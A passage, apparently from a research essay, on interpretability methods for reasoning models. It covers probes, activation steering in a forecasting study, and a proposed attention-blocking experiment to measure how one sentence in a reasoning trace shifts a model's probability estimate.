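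When the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the forced move followed the transplanted text. Editing activations that the probes could read gave only limited control. Reasoning also made the model's location harder to read from its activations, even as its moves became more consistent with the location the probes decoded. This is a clear reason not to assume that the quantity easiest to decode is the one that drives the answer.

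Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for internal features related to dates and knowledge of later events. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B made the model less likely to use knowledge of later events when predicting company takeovers and the growth of drug companies. But steering the features did not reliably change the answers to the prediction-market questions used to find them, and those answers were choices between options rather than probabilities.

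No one seems to have published a causal account of how a reasoning model estimates the probability of an event over a long trace. Researchers could start with several highway traces that end in different numbers and remove every stated estimate. They could then train a probe to predict each trace's final number from the activations at the end of each sentence, and compare its predictions with those of a reader who sees only the text. If the probe did better, the activations would contain information about the estimate that the reader could not get from the words.

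To test whether the sentence about the tow truck affects the estimate, the researchers could keep the whole trace but block all later tokens from attending to that sentence. Blocking only the final position would not be enough, because later sentences may already contain information from it, as Magistral's results suggest. The researchers would also need to block other sentences of similar length for comparison, since blocking any sentence could change the answer.

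The model might still write 80 because it tends to write round numbers. But researchers can calculate the probability that it would write each number from 0 to 100, then average the numbers, weighting each by its probability. If blocking the tow-truck sentence raised this average from 80 to 84, while blocking other sentences hardly changed it, the tow-truck sentence had lowered the estimate by about 4 points, even if the model wrote 80 both times.
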